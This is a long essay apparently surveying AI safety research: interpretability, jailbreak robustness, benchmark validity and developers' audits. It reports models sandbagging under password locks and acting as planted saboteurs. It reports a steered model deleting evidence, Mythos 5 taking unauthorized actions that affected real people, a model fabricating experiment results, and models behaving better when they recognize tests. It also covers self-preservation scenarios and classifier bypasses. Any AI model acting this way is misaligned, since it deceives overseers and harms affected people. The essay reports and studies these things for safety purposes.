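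Researchers who still want full understanding can reply that the science is unfinished and that it is too early to judge it by these tests. According to Hubinger, Olah hoped to turn a neural network into something like ordinary computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but faithful to the network and readable by people. Olah also expected networks to become easier to understand for a while as they improved, because weaker ones lack the capacity to represent clear concepts and use confused ones instead. If so, a poor result from one kind of autoencoder in 2025 is weak evidence about whether the larger goal is possible. Choosing the tasks beforehand is also risky, because researchers may not know which problem a discovery will solve until they have made it.

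*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a milder disagreement with Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" personality is. The researchers explored for a month or two before finding a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to it, and they thought of practical tests only after that. DeepMind's team accepted that a fixed task might have prevented this discovery, but thought most researchers lack the early access to new models that makes such exploration productive.

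The DeepMind team also conceded that it could not rule out complete reverse engineering succeeding, and called it "one bet among several". There is still disagreement about how to judge this work while it is in progress. Reconstruction error can be measured regularly, but the experience of 2024 suggests that it can fall for a long time without the method becoming more useful. A practical test can be unfair to a young method, but a failure on it is still informative.

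### Whether robustness research is making progress

The dispute about robustness concerns the whole program. Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr took the pessimistic side in a 2026 paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of them work at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich. Like Biggio, they find that progress has been slow even on images and that language models have made the problem harder to define. They argue that it has also become harder to solve and evaluate.

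Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image so that the correct answer would stay the same. Requests to a language model have no such limit, because developers want the model to avoid harmful answers whatever the request. Gradients are also less useful for text, because it consists of separate words rather than continuously varying pixels. People still find the most damaging requests more successfully than programs do. Adversarial training therefore tends to protect a model against attacks its developers already know, and defenses often fail once attackers adapt to them.

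Measuring success has also become less reliable. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. If a defense filters answers with a program that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through the same harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

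One reply that Rando and colleagues discuss is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be generally true but distinguish the average case from the worst case. Suppose that a defense stops 99.9% of attempts and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who tries 1,000 times will get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The defense is excellent for a customer who might come across an offensive answer by accident, but much less reassuring if a single success could help someone make a weapon.

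Another reply is that language models may be easier to protect than image classifiers in one respect. A language model should never explain how to make certain weapons, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must recognize a cat in some pictures and not in others. Some researchers have tried to use this difference by finding and blocking patterns of internal activity that precede harmful answers. Rando and colleagues respond that people can get the same knowledge through a series of innocent-looking questions, and that similar detectors for altered images turned out to be vulnerable.

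The best evidence for optimism comes from classifiers that are separate from the model they protect. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used language models to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. People paid for successful attacks then spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version. None found a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

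That version refused too many harmless requests. A later one increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal method. The classifiers had therefore made successful attacks much harder but not impossible.

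Rando and colleagues agree that layered defenses like these have clearly protected users. They object that outsiders cannot test such systems rigorously as they become more complicated and secret, and that security based on secrecy has failed badly in the past. The two sides disagree more about what should count as progress than about the facts. There has been little progress toward the kind of guarantee found in cryptography, which Mądry and colleagues had hoped for. The classifiers are still a real improvement by the standard a bank applies to a safe, which is acceptable if a burglar needs many hours to open it. They resemble the spam filters of 2004 more than the min-max formula, since a separate program decides which messages get through.

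### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark can fail even when no one attacks it, if its scores mostly reflect something other than what it is meant to measure. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested safety benchmarks for this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then checked whether the models that did well on a given safety benchmark were simply the more capable ones.

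A rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. If n models have different ranks on two tests, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, four of them differ by one place between the two rankings. The squared differences sum to 4, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The capability ranking alone would predict each model's safety rank to within one place.

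Scores on benchmarks of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics tracked general capability closely, but resistance to requests designed to bypass a model's safeguards did not. More capable models did worse on safety tests of dangerous knowledge, because they could answer more questions about weapons, as they could about other subjects. Ren, Basart and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

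A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model needs knowledge to give true answers, so scores on a good test of truthfulness should probably rise somewhat with capability. But such a benchmark gives little reason to fund truthfulness research separately, since commercial developers will raise the score anyway. The correlations also describe the models of 2024, and training that targets one property could weaken them.

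Planting a behavior in some models allows a more direct test of validity, because the researchers know which models have it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that designs a test for a given behavior, writes the code and analyzes the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it. The failures were concentrated among subtle and rare behaviors, which may matter most.

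None of this helps if a model conceals its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Some underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others performed normally but had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the auditors. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging.

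The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. Coin flips would have averaged 2.5 correct. Linear probes for deception were more informative than the models' answers, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and found no strong evidence that the autoencoders would have changed the result.

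Training on a single correct demonstration of how to answer a test question brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter much for a dangerous-capability evaluation, since the evaluator needs to know the best a model can do, whether or not it was hiding anything. But Taylor and colleagues warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag of their own accord.

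Auditors do much better against models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human researcher reviewed the results for up to two hours. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flips.

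The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was hard to pick out among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved erratically. The human researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues had encountered a familiar problem with using averages to test for danger, since an average can hide a few acts of sabotage even when they are the most important thing about a model.

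### Failures of a method and failures of its ancestry

Sparse autoencoders and the linear probes that beat them in the DeepMind experiment both have origins outside AI safety. The mathematics of sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience and signal processing, and linear probes came from earlier research on language models. The idea of comparing both methods on held-out data also came from outside the field. The experiment therefore changed the ranking of two inherited methods but gave no reason to prefer methods with a different origin. To attribute the poor results to a method's origin, one would need to find a task where methods from one community fail and methods from another succeed.

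*AuditBench* allows a small comparison of tools by origin. One of its tools was the logit lens, which first appeared on LessWrong, and it helped as little as the sparse autoencoders did. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, owes much to alignment researchers such as Alex Turner. One version was among the best tools that worked inside the model. Another, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The differences between tools with similar origins were therefore at least as large as the differences between origins. All of these tools also used ordinary machine-learning techniques.

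No comparable test exists for MIRI's technical proposals. An auditor can run a probe on any open-weight model in an afternoon, but utility indifference is a condition on an idealized agent's utility function, and a language model has no such function that anyone can read or edit. Nobody can yet try the proposal on a real network, so it hasn't been shown to fail on one. The classical writers did influence which flaws the researchers chose to plant in these experiments. Hidden objectives and sabotage by a model are much closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn than to anything in the literature on spam or image recognition, and without those worries the auditors might have looked for mislabeled images instead.

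## Evidence from use by AI developers and evaluators

AI companies kept using sparse autoencoders and other inherited methods even after these had done poorly in some controlled tests. The system cards they publish with new models are the best record of this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is more than 200 pages long and covers benchmarks, red-teaming, classifiers that screen requests, tests of whether a model can sabotage work unnoticed, and an automated audit in which AI investigators examined each model about 4,100 times. Because a company chooses what to put in its own card, the card is weak evidence that a model is safe but better evidence of where the company put its effort.

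### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

During tests before its September 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the UK AI Security Institute saw such remarks 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Models rarely misbehave after making these remarks. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved much better than its predecessors, and Anthropic wanted to know how much of that improvement depended on recognizing tests. Discarding the runs with such remarks could not answer this, because a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

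The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activity from the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake content, fiction and machine-generated text were more active in the final version, as was a feature for text about AI safety, LessWrong and the rationalist movement around it. Many of the scenarios gave an AI a chance to avoid being replaced, so the model may have come to associate them with writing by people who worry about AIs doing that.

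To find out whether such features affected behavior, the researchers used steering. At every token they replaced the model's activity x with

x′ = x − c·v,

where v is a pattern connected with tests or fiction and c sets the strength of the change. They took ten patterns from the sparse autoencoder. They made four others by subtracting the model's activity on one sentence from its activity on a contrasting one. In one pair, the first sentence described an AI undergoing testing and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user.

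The unaltered Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80 of 100 scenarios meant to tempt it into misbehaving, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the patterns made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. In one scenario, the AI had leaked its company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence without leaving a log. The unaltered model refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. With the "testing" pattern suppressed, the model deleted the files, which suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

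The researchers also suppressed ten random features with equal strength. In about 1,000 runs, the model never misbehaved, so the misconduct probably did not come just from disturbing the network. But a pattern might combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, and the researchers chose the strengths by trial and error.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the scenarios. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios, so suppressing the most effective pattern removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage there. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misconduct only to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On scenarios about financial crime, its misconduct stayed at zero. Test recognition therefore explained some of the improvement, but apparently not all.

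The sparse autoencoder suggested useful hypotheses, but it was not the source of the "testing" pattern that led to the deleted files. A simpler method might have reached much the same conclusion, as in several of the controlled tests.

Another tool in the audit came from Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability. It exaggerates the differences between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method computes

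amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit).

Suppose only two next words are possible, and the score for "test" is 4 points below the alternative in the old model and 2 points below it in the new one. The probability of "test" is then about 2% in the old model and 12% in the new one. With α = 1, the gap disappears and the probability rises to 50%, which makes a rare tendency easy to see. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more frequent, and they often appeared earlier.

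### Reading activations in 2026

Anthropic used steering again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* says the company looked in the model's activity for signs that it recognized tests without saying so, then checked whether suppressing them changed its behavior. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the same card, reports that steering with patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering with patterns for negative ones made them less common, which few people would have guessed from the model's answers. *Section 4b*, from the same guide, adds that Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features to search training transcripts for signs of reward hacking and deception.

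For the September card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mainly read the model's internal activity instead of changing it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder describes the activity at one token in words. An AI investigator used the autoencoder on conversations that monitoring had flagged, looking for differences between the model's internal activity and its answers. In one conversation, an early version of the model reported results from trial runs of a computer game, though it had no means of running the game. The autoencoder described the passage as an invented account of an experiment.

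Anyone could confirm the reading in this case because the transcript showed that no run had taken place. Readings about motives are harder to check. *White-Box Interpretability* warns that an earlier tool of this type could produce made-up readings, and Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading activations did not improve predictions of behavior. Anthropic relied on this less secure type of evidence when it reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 recognized some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

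Two LessWrong authors raised a related problem in November, after the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quoted Anthropic's finding that recognizing a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objected that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result.

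peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a cheap way of measuring this. Adding one sentence to a prompt, to tell the model it was in a benchmark of agent behavior, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence only moved Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial environment. But it measures a cause, as the steering of Sonnet 4.5 did, while a count of transcripts does not.

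### Safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Separate classifiers on Fable 5 screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for requests that appeared meant to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some flagged requests were harmless.

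Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out every way around the safeguards, so it tried to make any such method slow and costly enough that Anthropic could catch people using it. High costs also deter the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model. The Fable 5 classifiers withstood more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks, though in a short test the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a general method of defeating them.

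When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with safeguards that can send requests to other models, overall behavior became slightly worse because the substitute models were somewhat less well behaved. The substitutes were also less capable of helping someone do serious harm.

Anthropic also briefly used steering as a safeguard. In Fable 5's system card, it announced that it would limit the model's usefulness for developing competing language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card, the company planned to alter some requests and steer the model without telling the user. After heavy criticism, it switched within 48 hours to openly substituting Opus 4.8.

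### Outside evaluators

Companies used outside testers for years before giving any of them a permanent place inside their organizations. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said it had given them early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside groups tested GPT-5 for scheming and for its ability to complete long tasks without help, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

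In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require the removal of information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks.

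OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four groups. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Their methods come from different places:

- **METR** measures what models can do without human help and how far AI speeds up AI research. It uses sets of tasks, much like a benchmark, along with staff surveys and internal records.
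- **Apollo Research** looks for deception and sabotage. Its page *Scheming research* lists work on six models in 2024 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its tests are behavioral experiments, but their subject comes from alignment research.
- **Goodfire** studies the inside of models, in the tradition of the Circuits work.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory that Jacob Steinhardt helped to found, builds tools with which AI systems examine other AI systems. It draws on research into describing neurons automatically, much of which began with image networks.

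The public may learn little even when outside evaluators have access. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment.

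### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the methods Google DeepMind wanted to combine. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Against misuse, it proposes testing for dangerous capabilities, then protecting the model from theft, limiting who may use it and monitoring that use.

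Their plan against misalignment has two lines of defense. Developers first try to build a model with the right aims, using AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone and training the model to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Because this may fail, they also use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage a misaligned model can do, much as a company limits what an untrustworthy employee can reach. Interpretability supports both lines. The results would go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers had long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

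Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further than a plan, because it shows another company actually using a similar form of argument. It defends a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The form of the argument comes from safety engineering, but the possibility it is meant to rule out is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

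### Techniques and the questions they answer

The same division appears in many of the methods that developers use.

| Method in use | Origin of the technique | Origin of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block or reroute requests | Spam filtering and computer security | Computer security and biosecurity: how to stop people from misusing a tool |
| Red-teaming and paid attacks | Military exercises and computer security | Computer security: how a determined opponent would get in |
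| Comparing versions of a model with a sparse autoencoder | Neuroscience and signal processing | Mixed: curiosity about what networks learn, and worry about hidden goals |
| Steering against recognition of tests | Partly alignment research, partly ordinary machine learning | Classical AI-risk writing: whether good behavior in a test will last |
| Scenarios in which a model faces replacement | Benchmarks and behavioral experiments | Classical AI-risk writing: whether an agent will protect itself |
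| Sabotage tests with a monitor watching | Computer security | Mostly classical AI-risk writing: whether an AI could act against its makers unnoticed |
| Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research | Benchmarks, surveys and productivity records | Classical AI-risk writing: whether machines will rapidly improve machines |

The UK AI Security Institute used an ordinary technique to study a classical question in its work on Sonnet 4.5. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that almost any agent has a reason to keep itself running. The institute put the model in scenarios where it learned that it would be replaced, had an automated judge classify its actions, and varied details of the scenarios to see which ones mattered. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. In many of the remaining cases, it gave reasons other than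 self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate.

This design resembles those used in experimental psychology. The institute also planned to make the tests more rigorous by following the advice of Summerfield and colleagues, who had compared research on scheming with earlier studies of ape language. A critique of animal research thus supplied some of the standards for answering a question that came from philosophers' arguments about hypothetical machines.

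METR's work on AI research is another example. I. J. Good's 1965 proposal about self-improving machines included no method of measurement. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether its model could replace junior researchers. By October, METR was estimating the speedup in AI research directly, at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

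### Whether findings changed releases

Tests of dangerous capabilities changed how Anthropic released its models. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies because of the model's hacking ability. It delayed the general release of a model with that ability until it had stronger safeguards, which took about two months.

Anthropic widened those safeguards partly because of a biology test. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from a gene-therapy company, following the old rule of scoring systems on examples they have not seen. Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic cited the result as one reason why blocking only a narrow set of bioweapons questions might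 no longer be enough, and it decided to send most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 to the weaker model.

Findings about alignment had less visible effects. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the steering results, partly because early users had seen no sudden change in behavior outside the tests. The company treated the model's suspicion that it was being tested as an urgent reason to make its test scenarios more realistic.

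A more serious finding came from the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to find hidden data in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it released Fable 5.1 in September.

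METR's disagreement did not stop a release either. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models four days later. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's judgment that these models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He also complained that the company had not said what result in its biology tests would have triggered the next biology threshold. Without a cutoff set in advance, an outsider cannot tell whether a different result would have changed the decision.

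The difference between the two kinds of finding may have a practical cause. If a model is good at designing viruses, a company can block that topic. When a model recognizes tests or takes reckless shortcuts, the company has no topic to block, so it has to retrain the model, restrict it altogether or accept the risk.

A method's use is also an imperfect guide to its value, because companies do some of this work to meet obligations and may keep using a method that finds little. Anthropic uses outside testers under a framework that covers its duties under California and European rules, and it had signed a White House agreement promising independent evaluation.

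Even a method that changes a release may not prevent harm. Anthropic knows how often its classifiers reroute a session, but not how many of those users would have carried out an attack, or how many then succeeded with another company's model. The clearest evidence would be cases where a safeguard stopped someone who was already preparing an attack and had no good substitute for the model. Counts of blocked requests are weaker evidence because they include many harmless questions from students and security professionals.

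## Estimates of where the leverage came from

Every estimate of an earlier group's leverage involves guesswork, because it depends on what developers would have used if the group had never existed, and records of what they do use cannot show that. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, put these guesses into an explicit formula. Leech was responding to the popular argument that AI safety was worth working on because hardly anyone else was doing so. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Leech thought such counts overlooked many academics whose ordinary research also helped.

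### A formula for the academic contribution

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Four quantities then determine how much of their work might help people control very advanced AI:

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
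- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

The relevant share of all AI research is

C·CS·SL + S·SL.

The first term covers research that helps by accident. A technique that keeps an image classifier accurate in fog makes the classifier more capable and makes a car that relies on it safer. If the technique would also help keep a far more advanced system reliable, it counts toward long-term safety too. The second term covers research aimed at short-term safety from the start.

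Nobody has measured these quantities. With the invented values C = 0.7, CS = 0.1, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.2, the first term is 0.014 and the second is 0.01. They add up to 2.4%, or 2,160 of 90,000 researchers. Leech then assumed that academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 432 dedicated researchers.

Leech used "dedicated researchers" to mean people at places such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, along with independent researchers. One rough count of them was 94, the number of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, since late 2018. If there were 100 dedicated researchers, the academics in this example would have supplied 432 of 532 units of value, or 81%.

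Both terms contain SL, so the formula is the same as SL × (C·CS + S), and the answer is proportional to SL. If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the estimate falls from 2,160 academics to 108, or about 22 after the discount. Leech acknowledged that the relevance of academic work would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate kinds of problem. He expressed high confidence that academics had made a notable contribution, but low confidence in the particular numbers. He tried to be conservative by leaving out industry, the social sciences, and academics' advantages in training students and influencing policy. Those omissions lower the estimate, but they don't correct for a value of SL that is much too high.

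### Two replies from safety researchers

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied in the comments that dedicated researchers had probably done about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. Shlegeris thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems.

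A 70% share implies a discount much larger than 80%. Suppose each of 100 dedicated researchers produces one unit of value. If their 100 units are 70% of the total, the academics produce the remaining 30%, or about 43 units. Divided among 2,160 academics, that is about 0.02 units each, a discount of about 98%.

But the same 70% is consistent with Leech's discount of 80% if only about 214 academics were doing relevant work. The model multiplies the number of relevant academics by the value of each one's work, so we can't tell from an estimate of the total which of the two is small. This matters to funders, because paying more academics to switch to relevant problems could help a great deal if the few who study them now do it fairly well. Paying for more such work would be a waste if thousands already do it and achieve little because they have other aims.

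Leech and Shlegeris also disagreed more about the total than about which researchers had more leverage. With an 80% discount, a dedicated researcher produces five times as much as a relevant academic, and with a 98% discount about fifty times as much. With either discount, an extra dedicated researcher is worth more than an extra academic, even if academics as a group have done most of the work. Neither discount is based on measurement. Another commenter guessed that researchers unaware of the larger risk might be only 10% less useful, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 98%.

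Leech had listed nine concrete cases, including adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behavior. Shlegeris pointed out that these covered two decades, while Leech rated two ideas that dedicated researchers had produced in 2019 alone as more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the examples that were readily available, and agreed that weighting by value would be better than a simple count. In a later comment, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

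Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, broadly agreed with Shlegeris. Shah accepted that some academic work was relevant but doubted that this made safety less neglected in any useful sense, since almost every cause has a large related academic field. Many academics study animals, for example, yet it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. Shah expected people outside the dedicated community to do much more safety work in the future, possibly more in companies than in universities.

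### Credit measured in years

Even a perfect count of who did the work would not show who had leverage. John Wentworth (2024), in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, argued that a discovery has little counterfactual impact if someone else would soon have made it. Wentworth's examples of discoveries with high counterfactual impact included Claude Shannon's information theory, whose closest precursor had appeared about 20 years earlier.

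If a method is worth v units for each year that people can use it, its inventor's impact is roughly

v × (t₀ − t₁),

where t₁ is the year the method appeared and t₀ is the year it would have appeared otherwise. Suppose that a university group publishes a way of examining neural networks in 2015, and that another group would have published it in 2016. If the method is worth 10 units a year, the first group's impact is 10 units. In 2022 a safety researcher uses the method to look for deception in language models, which nobody else would have tried until 2029. If that use is worth 4 units a year, the researcher's impact is 28 units. The university group gets no credit for those 28, because the method would have existed by 2022 anyway.

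Accounting for costs widens the difference. If the university group spent $5 million and the safety researcher spent $500,000, their leverage was 2 and 56 units per million dollars, respectively. Historians of the method would still be right to name the university group as its inventor.

The example also depends on the choice of t₀. If a company would have looked for deception in 2023, the safety researcher's impact falls from 28 units to 4.

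Making a discovery a year earlier is sometimes worth more than this formula suggests. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a science with one important discovery each year, each depending on the one before. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 would also bring all the later ones forward by a year. If every discovery is worth $1 billion a year, the gain is $1 billion every year for as long as the sequence continues. Research on circuits may have worked a little like this, since the difficulty of interpreting single neurons led to the idea of superposition, which gave researchers a reason to try sparse autoencoders.

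Dates also matter if a method has to be ready before some dangerous event. Suppose each year there is a 5% chance that someone builds a model that people can control only with a certain technique. Having the technique three years early then gives a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that it will be ready when it otherwise would not have been. If the danger comes much later, having the technique early doesn't provide this benefit.

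Being first doesn't guarantee influence either. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity decades before anyone else, but they had little effect until several scientists rediscovered them. The security researchers who used gradients to attack PDF detectors may similarly have had little influence on image recognition, because image researchers rediscovered the technique on their own.

Estimates also depend on whose absence one imagines, because a community can have a large counterfactual impact even when each of its researchers has little. Two teams independently applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, so losing one of them would not have delayed the method much. Both were close to the AI safety community, however, and the delay might have been longer if that whole community had never existed.

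Counterfactual credits also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a test for self-copying needs both a question from classical AI-risk writing and a method from benchmark research, and neither would have come from anywhere else. The test would not exist if either were missing, so each deserves full counterfactual credit for it. Asking what percentage came from each side then makes little sense. One can still ask which ingredient was more likely to have arisen on its own, and people who agree about the history give four different answers.

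### Mainstream research

The simplest answer is that mainstream researchers deserve the credit, since they supplied most of the methods. They also had strong reasons to continue. Ben Garfinkel described a cleaning robot built to minimize dust, which might throw out dusty valuables or tear open a couch to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so a company has to give it better goals before selling it. On this view, companies will pay for a good deal of alignment research because they need it to sell their products.

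One commenter on Leech's essay, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, said their team had to build more models to detect unusual images, including some that checked whether a scan showed the right body part. They thought that most companies using machine learning faced similar problems, and that donors worried about AI risk were spending too much on research that industry would do anyway. The commenter made an exception for the Circuits work. They thought most research on explaining models produced attractive pictures that did little to show how a model works, and that studies of individual neurons and weights were rare.

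These examples show that mainstream research contributed a great deal, but also that anyone who paid to expand it had less leverage. If a hospital needs reliable image models and can afford them, a donor who gives more money to the engineers building them may speed up the work by only a few months. The argument is weaker for problems that cost the developer little. A company loses sales if its robot destroys furniture, but it may not notice that a model behaves well only during tests.

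### People and money from the AI-risk community

A second answer is that the leverage came from those who put more people and money behind a new use for existing methods. In 2020 Andrew Critch wrote a guide for researchers considering such a move. Critch rated ten areas on how much they helped prevent catastrophes comparable to human extinction, how much they taught the people working in them, and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. All scores are out of 10, and Critch called them entirely subjective.

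| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
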